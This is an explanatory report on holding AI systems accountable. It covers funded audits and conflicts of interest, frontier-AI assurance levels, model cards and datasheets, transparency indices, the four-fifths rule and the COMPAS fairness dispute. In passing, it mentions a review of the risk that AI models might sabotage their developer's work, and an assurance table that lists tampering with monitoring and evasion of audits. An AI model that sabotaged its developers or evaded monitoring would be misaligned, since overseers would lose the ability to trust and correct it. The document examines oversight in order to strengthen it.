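An outside auditor paid by the company is in a weaker position, as in the audits of two sellers of hiring software. Pymetrics hired academics to audit its screening tool and gave them access to its code. It marketed the result as a third-party audit, although it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue hired ORCAA, which reviewed the documentation for one of its assessments but did not independently test its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, told the survey's researchers that she can't demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me".

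Evidence from other industries suggests that auditors are less strict when they depend on the businesses they inspect. *Outsider Oversight* cites a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when a central fund paid them than when the firms they inspected did. Car owners tend not to return to emissions-testing stations that fail their cars. A study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. None of these cases involves AI, but AI auditors who depend on the companies they audit face the same incentive, and there is little reason to think they would resist it better.

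Raji and her colleagues therefore propose that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit. They also suggest an oversight board modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The new board could discipline auditors and stop them selling other services to the companies they audit. These changes may become harder to make the longer they are delayed. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital, but argues that the field's form is not yet fixed.

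### Auditing the whole company

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose giving outsiders the access that insiders have. The proposal covers developers whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the most capable systems. Private auditors would use confidential information to check these companies' claims about safety and security, and public authorities would oversee the auditors. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could recruit enough experts to do the audits themselves. Some of the more than forty authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the plan.

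The auditors would examine the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together. A finding can be correct about one part of a company and misleading about the rest, which the proposal calls an *abstraction error*. The audits of DNA software that left out the analyst are a good example from another field. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways for it to happen at an AI company:

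- The auditor tests the best-behaved model, while the company also runs riskier ones, perhaps only internally.
- The company changes the filters, tools or instructions around a model after the audit.
- Each part is safe alone, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help to cause harm as part of an agent that takes many steps.
- The public product is secure, but the trained model sits on a poorly protected server. A thief could copy it and run it without the safeguards.

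Few auditors could rule out all of these, so the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how far to trust an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Time and evidence | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually weeks. Black-box access to several versions and a few internal documents. | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
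| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some access to the model's internals, interviews across the company, repeats of its own tests. | We reproduced the company's test results, and it followed its own rules for this release. | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to models, and authority to examine any decision. | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size. | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
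| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records. | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat. | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, not that the company is safer. An AAL-3 audit could leave little doubt that a company's safeguards are terrible. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, so a clean result shouldn't reassure anyone who suspects the company of lying.

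Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report, which covered the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work, among the first AAL-1 audits. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible, but they hoped that heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

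Even a thorough audit goes out of date, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing their systems. Under the proposal, each finding would state the conditions it depends on, such as the version of the model and its safety settings, and would lapse or be downgraded if those conditions changed materially. Auditors would review slow-moving things like safety culture once or twice a year, and return after a major release or a serious incident. Software would track daily changes in how the system behaves. But there is no agreed threshold for how large a change should cancel a finding. If it is too low, auditors will constantly repeat work, and if it is too high, companies will cite audits of systems they no longer run.

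Brundage and colleagues admit that the proposal doesn't solve the payment problem. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. At lower levels the company could still pay, but the lead auditor could not own shares in it, and the audit firm should not depend heavily on one client. In other industries, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees raises concern, but there are so few frontier developers that auditors might struggle to stay below that share. Insurers, customers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay instead of the company. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options because there is little evidence on which works best, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

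The plan would also do little for someone like Mobley. It covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI, but its list of risks does not mention discrimination. It also leaves out companies that only deploy other developers' systems, as most employers do.

Outsiders with deep access may also lose some of their freedom to publish. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full audit report, while everyone else would get a redacted version or a summary. Buolamwini and Gebru could publish every error rate they measured because the companies had given them no confidential information.

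## The case for published documentation

A model card is a one- or two-page record of what a model is for and how well it works, and it should take much less work than an audit. For *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), one team member wrote cards for 42 models, spending about 40 minutes on each. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of leading AI companies to examine models' internals, read governance records and interview staff. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 40 minutes doesn't include running the tests that a good card reports. Still, anyone can read a published card for free, while a confidential audit report reaches only a few people.

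Documentation also lets buyers and critics compare products, provided every vendor answers the same questions. A developer that has published an error rate, or listed a use as unsuitable, can't easily claim later that it didn't know about the problem. Bovens argues that accountability starts when an organisation gives information about its conduct. Mobley had to sue to get that information. With good documentation, applicants and employers would have some of it before anyone went to court.

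Gebru and Mitchell, who used to head Google's ethical AI team, led the writing of two influential proposals for such records, one for data and one for models.

### Datasheets for datasets

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating conditions, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed similar documentation for the data used to train and test models. A skewed dataset can affect every model trained on it.

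Their questions follow the life of a dataset:

- **Motivation:** who created it, for what purpose, and who paid.
- **Composition:** what each entry represents, what is missing, what errors it contains, and which groups of people appear in what proportions.
- **Collection:** how the creators got the data, what they paid the workers who gathered it, and whether the people in it knew and consented.
- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** what the creators changed, and whether they kept the original.
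- **Uses:** whether anyone has already used the data for some task, and whether its make-up limits future uses, as *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises this group.
- **Distribution and maintenance:** how other people can get the data, and who keeps it up to date.

In a collection of résumés, the labels may matter most. If "qualified" only means that a recruiter once hired the person, a model trained on the data will learn that recruiter's preferences. A datasheet would let a developer discover this before training the model.

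Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers. They also didn't want software to fill in the answers, because answering is supposed to make the creators think. They advise reading every question before collecting any data, while the plan is still easy to change. But they say clearly that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed documenting models with a nine-section card. The *intended use* section covers the tasks and users the developers had in mind. It also lists *out-of-scope uses*, which people might plausibly try but shouldn't. The idea came partly from warning labels on food and toys. One of the paper's two sample cards is for software that scores how toxic an online comment is. Its intended use is to help human moderators, and fully automated moderation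 is out of scope.

The card should also give results for each group of people and for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues explain why with a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges saw no discrimination because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. A table of error rates can hide the same problem if it has a row for women and a row for Black people but none for Black women.

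Here is a short card for an invented résumé-screening tool. The error rates are calculated for equal numbers of qualified applicants in each combination of sex and age.

| Section | Entry on the card | What an outsider could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2.1, March 2026. Built on another company's language model. Includes an address for questions. | Which version did the employer use? Who tested the underlying model? |
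| Intended use | Ranking applicants for office jobs, for recruiters who also read the résumés. **Out of scope:** automatic rejection; warehouse and driving jobs. | Did a recruiter read this application? Can an employer switch on automatic rejection anyway? |
| Factors | Sex and age. The vendor had no data on race or disability. | Why did the vendor sell the tool without testing these? |
| Metrics | The share of qualified applicants who score below 60 out of 100. "Qualified" means that two recruiters thought so. | Do employers use the same cutoff? How reliable were the recruiters? |
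| Evaluation data | 4,000 past applications to three banks. | Would a hospital get the same results? |
| Training data | Confidential, but 68% of the résumés came from men. | Did the model learn from past hiring decisions? |
| Quantitative analyses | Men 12%, women 14%. Under 40 11%, 40 or over 15%. Men under 40 14%, men 40 or over 10%, women under 40 8%, women 40 or over 20%. | Why does the tool reject one in five qualified women aged 40 or over? |
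| Ethical considerations | The tool may repeat past discrimination, so the vendor removed names. | Did removing names change the error rates? |
| Caveats and recommendations | Test again before changing the cutoff. | Has the employer done this? |

The tool rejects qualified women aged 40 or over at two and a half times the rate for younger women, even though the gaps by sex alone (two points) and age alone (four points) may not alarm anyone. The card also reports only one kind of error. Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing every kind and explaining which ones the developers tried hardest to reduce, because people disagree about which errors matter.

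A card like this could help with the problem of many hands. If the tool fails at a task the card lists as an intended use, the vendor has to explain why. If an employer used it to reject people automatically, against the vendor's written advice, the employer bears more of the responsibility. A rejection that arrives in the middle of the night, like Mobley's from Unum, would at least be a reason to ask whether anyone had read the application.

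But a vendor can abuse the out-of-scope list by selling a tool with an automatic-rejection switch, listing automatic rejection as out of scope, and blaming every customer who uses the switch. So the list is fair evidence against an employer only if the vendor designed and sold the product to match it.

### System cards and audit cards

Employers use a model together with the software and safeguards around it, and a *system card* describes all of these. For the résumé tool, it would include the settings an employer can change and what the recruiter sees on screen. Leading AI developers publish system cards with major releases, and much of the content covers tests for dangerous abilities.

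It is hard to know how much to trust such tests without knowing who ran them and under what conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a record of the evaluation itself, which could be a separate document or part of a system card. An *audit card* covers the evaluators' expertise and background, what they tested, and how. It also covers their access, time and budget, how the company chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. For example, outsiders' finding of no age bias in the résumé tool means much less if the vendor paid them, gave them two days and picked the applications they tested.

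Staufer and colleagues looked for this information in 20 reports on advanced models, written by developers and outside evaluators from 2023 to 2025. Only seven reports specified the evaluators' access or resources. Three covered how the organisation chose its evaluators, their contracts or their conflicts of interest, and those three mostly described people recruited for comparison with the model. None set out which changes to the system would make the results obsolete. The scores measure how much each report disclosed, so a poorly documented test may still have been a good one, but readers cannot tell.

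### What developers fill in

The largest study of model cards is now mostly of historical interest. Liang and colleagues examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as it stood in October 2022. Only about 43% of its 74,970 models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most people who downloaded a model could read something about it.

The cards mostly described how developers had built their models. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. Evaluation sections tended to give overall results rather than the results by group that were central to Mitchell and colleagues' proposal. The researchers found sections by searching for keywords, so the percentages don't measure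 the sections' quality. Software that fills in part of the card automatically produced about 85% of the few sections on environmental impact. Gebru and colleagues had hoped to avoid this kind of automation with datasheets.

Developers might write better cards if cards attracted users. Liang and colleagues tested this by adding cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation and comparing their downloads with those of 92 similar models. The first batch of 26 models did no better than the comparison group, though Thanksgiving fell in the weeks after their cards went up and may have hidden an effect. Downloads rose by 29% for the second batch of 16. It is therefore uncertain whether writing a card attracts users.

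*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on large companies. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products can run on. The index gives each developer a point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses, from the sources of its training data to its policy on whistleblowers. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

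The fall is partly due to a harder test. Only nine of the 100 criteria stayed the same. For example, companies used to get a point for loosely describing what a model could do, and now they have to list the abilities they specifically trained it for. The group of companies also changed. Only seven submitted reports, compared with 14 the year before, and Wan and colleagues searched public sources for information on six others.

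Transparency probably did get worse, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and fewer companies described the stages of training. Still, the two averages are a poor measure of how much transparency declined.

The differences between companies are easier to interpret. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's result suggests that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list. However, IBM estimated that its model cost only about $10 million to build, so the company may have fewer secrets worth protecting. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and so want to know more about it. If that is right, documentation works best for customers who can switch suppliers, and less well for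 people such as job applicants, who can't.

### Does disclosure make a company answer?

Companies disclose much more about some subjects than others. All 13 companies in the 2025 index published their terms of use and their permitted and prohibited uses. Only four tested their model's risks before release and published the results alongside the model, and eight disclosed nothing about the size or make-up of their training data. For AI agents, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries.

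Wan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Terms of use can help a company defend itself in court, while publishing risks might encourage lawsuits, and copyright cases discourage openness about training data. This is a serious problem for the argument that documentation commits a developer, because developers have the most reason to leave blank the entries that would be most useful to critics.

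Even a complete record may be wrong or misleading. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being good at the task. Brundage and colleagues add that some details should stay confidential and others take an expert to interpret, so publication alone can't justify trust in the most capable systems.

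Somebody also has to act on the record. The index's researchers became a kind of forum when they sent each company its draft scores and invited a response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated 19 of the 100 entries, and their scores rose by almost ten points. The exchange produced answers that the original documents had not provided. But the only penalty was a bad score, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little reason to aim for a high one.

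The people affected by a model are in a weaker position than these researchers. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that affected people would use model cards to seek remedies, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better. A rejected job applicant would have to find out which tool the employer used, find the right version of its card, and understand what the error rates mean.

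Supporters can reply that documentation makes audits possible. Brundage and colleagues define their audits partly as checks on a developer's claims, so the developer must first make some. With the invented card, an auditor could try to reproduce the 20% error rate for older women and look up the cutoff each employer uses. Buolamwini and Gebru had no such documentation to start from for Gender Shades, whereas SMACTR's auditors have the product team's documents before they begin their review.

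This reply is convincing, but it supports documentation as preparation for accountability, not as a substitute for audits. It also depends on developers filling in entries they would rather leave blank, which probably requires a law.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with penalties set to start a year later. Developers must publish a summary of the data used to train each model, following a template from the EU's AI Office. This should increase disclosure in one of the areas where the index finds the least. However, Wan and colleagues note that the Act requires these developers to publish little else. The accompanying voluntary code of practice only encourages companies to consider publishing more of what they document.

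California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model that includes its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also publish their approach to managing catastrophic risks, summaries of their risk assessments, and how much outside evaluators took part. The act does not require developers to publish error rates by group.

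## The case for measuring fairness with numbers

A single rejection rarely proves discrimination. Mobley's rejection by Unum could have come from a biased tool, a crude filter or a strong field of candidates, and he can't tell which. Comparing rejection rates across thousands of applicants by race, sex or age may reveal a pattern that none of them could have seen alone. This is the main argument for fairness metrics, and it holds even when nobody meant to discriminate.

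Numbers also let people follow a system over time. By repeating an earlier measurement, Raji and Buolamwini showed that three companies' products had improved for darker-skinned women. Regulators can enforce a minimum ratio much more easily than an instruction to treat people fairly. A table of error rates also makes it obvious when a recruiter makes more mistakes about one group than another, which the recruiter is unlikely to write down.

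### The four-fifths rule

American employment regulators have used a fairness metric since 1978, when four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against workplace discrimination. The guidelines' section on record-keeping, the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), contains the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, meaning an impact ratio below 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact". The invented screening tool with equal error rates for groups A and B had an impact ratio of 0.70, so it would fall below that threshold.

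The rule covers race, sex and ethnicity but not age, so it doesn't directly apply to the age claim in Mobley's lawsuit. Employers are supposed to keep records of whom they select. If they don't, and a group makes up a smaller share of their workforce than of the local labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

The rule is a guide to the first step of a longer legal test, so an employer that falls below 0.8 hasn't necessarily broken the law. The test grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that the law also covered practices that were "fair in form, but discriminatory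 in operation".

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the current test. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning that it falls more heavily on one group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

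The employer might show that the invented tool's scores predict performance and that group A had more qualified applicants. An applicant might reply that the tool would work just as well without one of its questions, and that the ratio would then rise to 0.85. The original ratio is grounds for this argument but isn't enough to settle it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, warn against treating the 80% threshold as the whole of the law, an easy mistake to make when programmers turn the rule into code. New York City's audit law for hiring tools also uses the impact ratio.

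### How chance affects the ratio

Suppose a fair tool gives every applicant the same chance of advancing. One group will still usually do a little better than the other by luck. If each group has 20 applicants, and ten advance from one and eight from the other, the ratio of their advancement rates is 0.8. If one fewer person advances from the second group, the ratio drops to 0.7.

The table shows how often such a tool would fall below 0.8 by chance alone. It assumes two equally sized groups and counts a failure by either.

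| Applicants in each group | Chance of advancing | Expected number advanced in each group | How often the fair tool falls below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 56% |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | Almost never |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 47% |

The last row matters most for hiring, because employers often reject nearly everyone. Even with a thousand applicants per group, only about 20 from each group advance, so the ratio depends on a few people. Chance can also hide discrimination by lifting an unfair tool's ratio above the threshold.

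Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. The agencies can then look at a longer period or at the same procedure used elsewhere. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. The guidelines require practical significance because, with enough applicants, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant.

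A ratio is hard to interpret if the audit doesn't report the number of people it is based on. Interpretation gets harder when auditors examine combinations such as women aged 40 or over, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, because each combination contains fewer people. Small numbers aren't a good reason to skip the combinations, since auditors can pool data from several employers or give a range of plausible values, though pooling may hide one employer's bad results.

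### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over fairness metrics concerns COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years.

Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) found in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that COMPAS was about as accurate for both races, with correct predictions for 59% of white defendants and 63% of Black defendants. But its mistakes more often hurt Black defendants and favoured white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants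 and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, reanalysed the data. In its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its current brand, Equivant, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Its main argument was that COMPAS had similar precision for each race, meaning that roughly the same share of Black and white defendants labelled high risk went on to reoffend. A judge could therefore read a high score the same way for a Black defendant as for a white one.

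Both sides had their facts broadly right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the scores of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. Using ProPublica's definition of "high risk" as a score above 4, she confirmed that precision was about equal for the two groups but the error rates were not. Some critics thought this cutoff was too low and preferred 7, but the error rates were still clearly unequal at 7.

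ProPublica's data contained a mistake, and correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The correction changes the precision figures, which Northpointe relied on, but has little effect on the error rates. A more serious problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, that bias affects every figure used by both sides.

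### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the conflict follows from arithmetic. In a group of *N* people, the *base rate*, *p*, is the share who reoffend. PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision, FNR is the false negative rate and FPR is the false positive rate.

1. *Np* of them reoffend, and the tool correctly flags a share (1 − FNR) of these. So there are *Np*(1 − FNR) true positives.
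2. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend. For every true positive there must therefore be (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, which makes *Np*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV in total.
3. The false positive rate is this number divided by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who don't reoffend.

*N* cancels, which leaves

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the first bracket, which depends on the base rate, can differ between them. Here are two invented groups of 1,000, each with a precision of 70% and a false negative rate of 30%.

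| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Reoffend, flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Reoffend, not flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Don't reoffend, flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Don't reoffend, not flagged | 350 | 610 |
| Precision | 350/500 = 70% | 210/300 = 70% |
| False negative rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/300 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 ≈ 12.9% |

People who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in group 1 as in group 2. By the formula, reducing group 1's false positive rate to 12.9% without changing the precision would require the tool to miss 70% of the people in group 1 who reoffend. The developer can't raise group 2's rate to 30% instead, because at this precision it can't exceed about 18.4%, even if the tool catches every reoffender. As long as the tool flags anyone wrongly and the base rates differ, the groups must differ in precision,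 false positive rate or the share of reoffenders missed. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who get a score of 60%, 60% should reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
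- **Balance for the positive class.** People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** So should people who don't reoffend.

All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people who reoffend and *y* the average score of people who don't. Then *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *x* + *y*) = *y*. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* is different, the equation can hold for both only when *y* is 0 and *x* is 1, which means the tool predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can nearly satisfy all three conditions only when its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

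### Choosing between metrics

Defenders of measurement argue that the theorems support the use of fairness metrics, because somebody has to choose which inequality to accept and metrics bring that choice into the open. Kleinberg and colleagues' result holds for any method of assigning risk scores, including a panel of human experts. If Broward County stopped using COMPAS and asked judges to estimate the risks, the judges would face the same conflict, but nobody would have a table showing how they resolved it.

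Metrics can also show the consequences of each choice. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives one sentence to everyone labelled high risk and a shorter one to everyone labelled low risk. Among people who don't reoffend, the gap in average sentence between two groups equals the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. If a high-risk label adds 12 months and the false positive rate is about 17 percentage points higher in group 1 than in group 2, non-reoffenders in group 1 serve about two months more on average. A legislature can debate whether a two-month gap is acceptable more easily than it can debate a formula.

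Mathematics can't determine which fairness measure to use. Equal false positive rates seem most important when a false alarm keeps someone in jail, and equal precision when a judge needs to know what a score means. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Selbst and colleagues go further, doubting that any formula can capture it.

### When the number becomes the target

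Defenders of measurement face a harder criticism from people who are skilled at it. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues argue that requiring a decision-maker to satisfy popular fairness metrics can harm the groups those metrics are meant to protect. In their simulation of college admissions, satisfying such metrics produced a less diverse and less academically prepared class than the college could have chosen by aiming for diversity and preparation directly.

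Error rates can also improve without anyone being better off. Suppose the police arrest another 500 low-risk people from group 1 for trivial offences, the tool scores them all as low risk, and none reoffends. The group's false positive rate halves, from 30% to 15%, because the group now has 1,000 non-reoffenders instead of 500. But the tool still wrongly flags the same 150 people as high risk, and 500 more people have been arrested.

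Ignoring a protected trait to prevent discrimination can lead to unfair results. Women tend to reoffend less than men with similar records, so a risk score that leaves out sex may overstate their risk and lead courts to keep some of them in jail needlessly.

This seems a strong argument against making developers satisfy a metric whatever the consequences, but a much weaker one against measuring, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues want decision-makers to compare the consequences of different policies. That takes at least as much data as checking a metric does.

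The Office of Legal Counsel makes a legal version of the complaint in its June 2026 opinion, arguing that the threat of liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. One of its examples is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself unlawful discrimination. The Office calls the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional and argues that unequal results should matter only as evidence of likely intent to discriminate. An employer would need only a rational business purpose for its test, and the applicant would have to prove that an alternative worked equally well.

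New Haven's mistake was to treat a disparity as proof of discrimination. Under the three-step test, the city could have defended the exam as relevant to the job. Intent is also a poor standard for AI hiring tools. As Burrows (2026) points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, these tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing civil rights law to such tools. In Judge Lin's hypothetical about historically Black colleges, a search for discriminatory intent among the employers would find none.

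According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion doesn't change the statute or end claims brought by individuals or under state law, and it expressly excludes age discrimination. But the article also reports that the EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, and that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The four-fifths rule may therefore soon lose its main federal enforcer, though auditors and courts could keep using the ratio.

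### Metrics for language models

All these metrics assume a decision, such as advancing or rejecting an applicant, and a known group of people it affects. But a general-purpose language model might write poems, summarise medical records and rank résumés. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024), Jacy Anthis, Kristian Lum and colleagues argue that the standard definitions of fairness either don't extend logically to such a model or aren't feasible, because there are too many combinations of users, tasks and groups to check. They recommend testing models in particular contexts instead.

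Many developers have relied on artificial tests for bias, such as checking whether a model links "nurse" with "she". In *Bias in Language Models* (2024), Lum, Anthis and colleagues compared these tests with more realistic tasks, including writing bedtime stories. The model that looked least biased on the artificial tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased on the realistic tasks. The study covered only gender and occupations, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, but it is a good reason to distrust a general "bias score" on a model card.

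Measurement works better when a model has a specific job. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Johann Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had several models assess real applications for teaching posts, changing details, such as names, that suggest an applicant's race or gender. They found moderate disparities. This kind of paired test has long been used on landlords and employers, and it doesn't require anyone to know which applicants were qualified. But it measures only whether the model responds to those signals, so a model could pass and still favour experience that one group has had fewer chances to get.

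## The case that fairness depends on social context

Suppose a vendor tests a hiring tool and finds equal error rates for men and women. An employer buys it, and its recruiters take a second look at some of the men the tool rejected but at none of the women. The vendor's figures are still correct, but the hiring is unfair. Selbst and colleagues think such cases show that it is a mistake to call a model fair by itself, because fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice.

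They call the mistake an *abstraction error*. Abstraction means describing something by chosen inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Computer science students learn it at the start of their first course, and programmers could hardly work without it. The error is to ignore the court or employer using a system and then call the system "fair", a word that only makes sense when applied to the court or employer. Two of the five authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had earlier helped turn the four-fifths rule into a formula. The paper gives that formula as an example of the problem, so they are partly correcting their own work.

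### Three frames

Selbst and colleagues describe three places to draw the boundary around a system.

| Frame | What it includes | What someone can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The model, which links data about people to labels such as "qualified" | Accuracy on new cases | Whether the data and labels are any good |
| Data | Also the choice of data and labels, and who belongs to which group | Fairness metrics | What people do with the output |
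| Sociotechnical | Also the people and institutions that use the model | Fairness of the final decision | Whatever the auditor decides is too remote |

In the algorithmic frame, the developer of a hiring tool asks only how well it predicts which applicants recruiters will call qualified. Fairness can't be defined within this frame. In the data frame, the developer can also ask whether the recruiters' labels were biased against women, and whether the tool makes more mistakes about women than about men. Most research on fair machine learning goes no further than the data frame, including the work on COMPAS and the impossibility results. The sociotechnical frame also includes the recruiter who reads the score and the employer who sets the cutoff.

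### When judges overrule the tool

The *framing trap* is promising fairness for a whole system after modelling only part of it. The paper's example is a tool that advises judges on whom to release before trial. The tool produces a risk score, but what matters to the defendant is whether the judge grants release, sets bail or orders detention.

Here is an invented case with two groups of defendants. To keep it simple, the judges always follow the tool when it recommends detention.

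| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tool recommends release | 600 | 600 |
| Judges overrule the recommendation | 60 (10%) | 150 (25%) |
| Released | 540 | 450 |
| Detained | 460 | 550 |

The tool recommends release at the same rate for both groups, so its impact ratio is 1. The ratio for actual releases is 450/540, or about 0.83, and 90 more people from group 2 are in jail. The developer's claim of equal treatment is therefore true only of the recommendations, not the outcome.

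These figures don't prove that the judges are biased, because the judges may know of something the tool doesn't account for, such as a threat to a witness. But an audit of the tool alone would not reveal the gap. Judges can also correct a biased tool, so that the releases come out equal.

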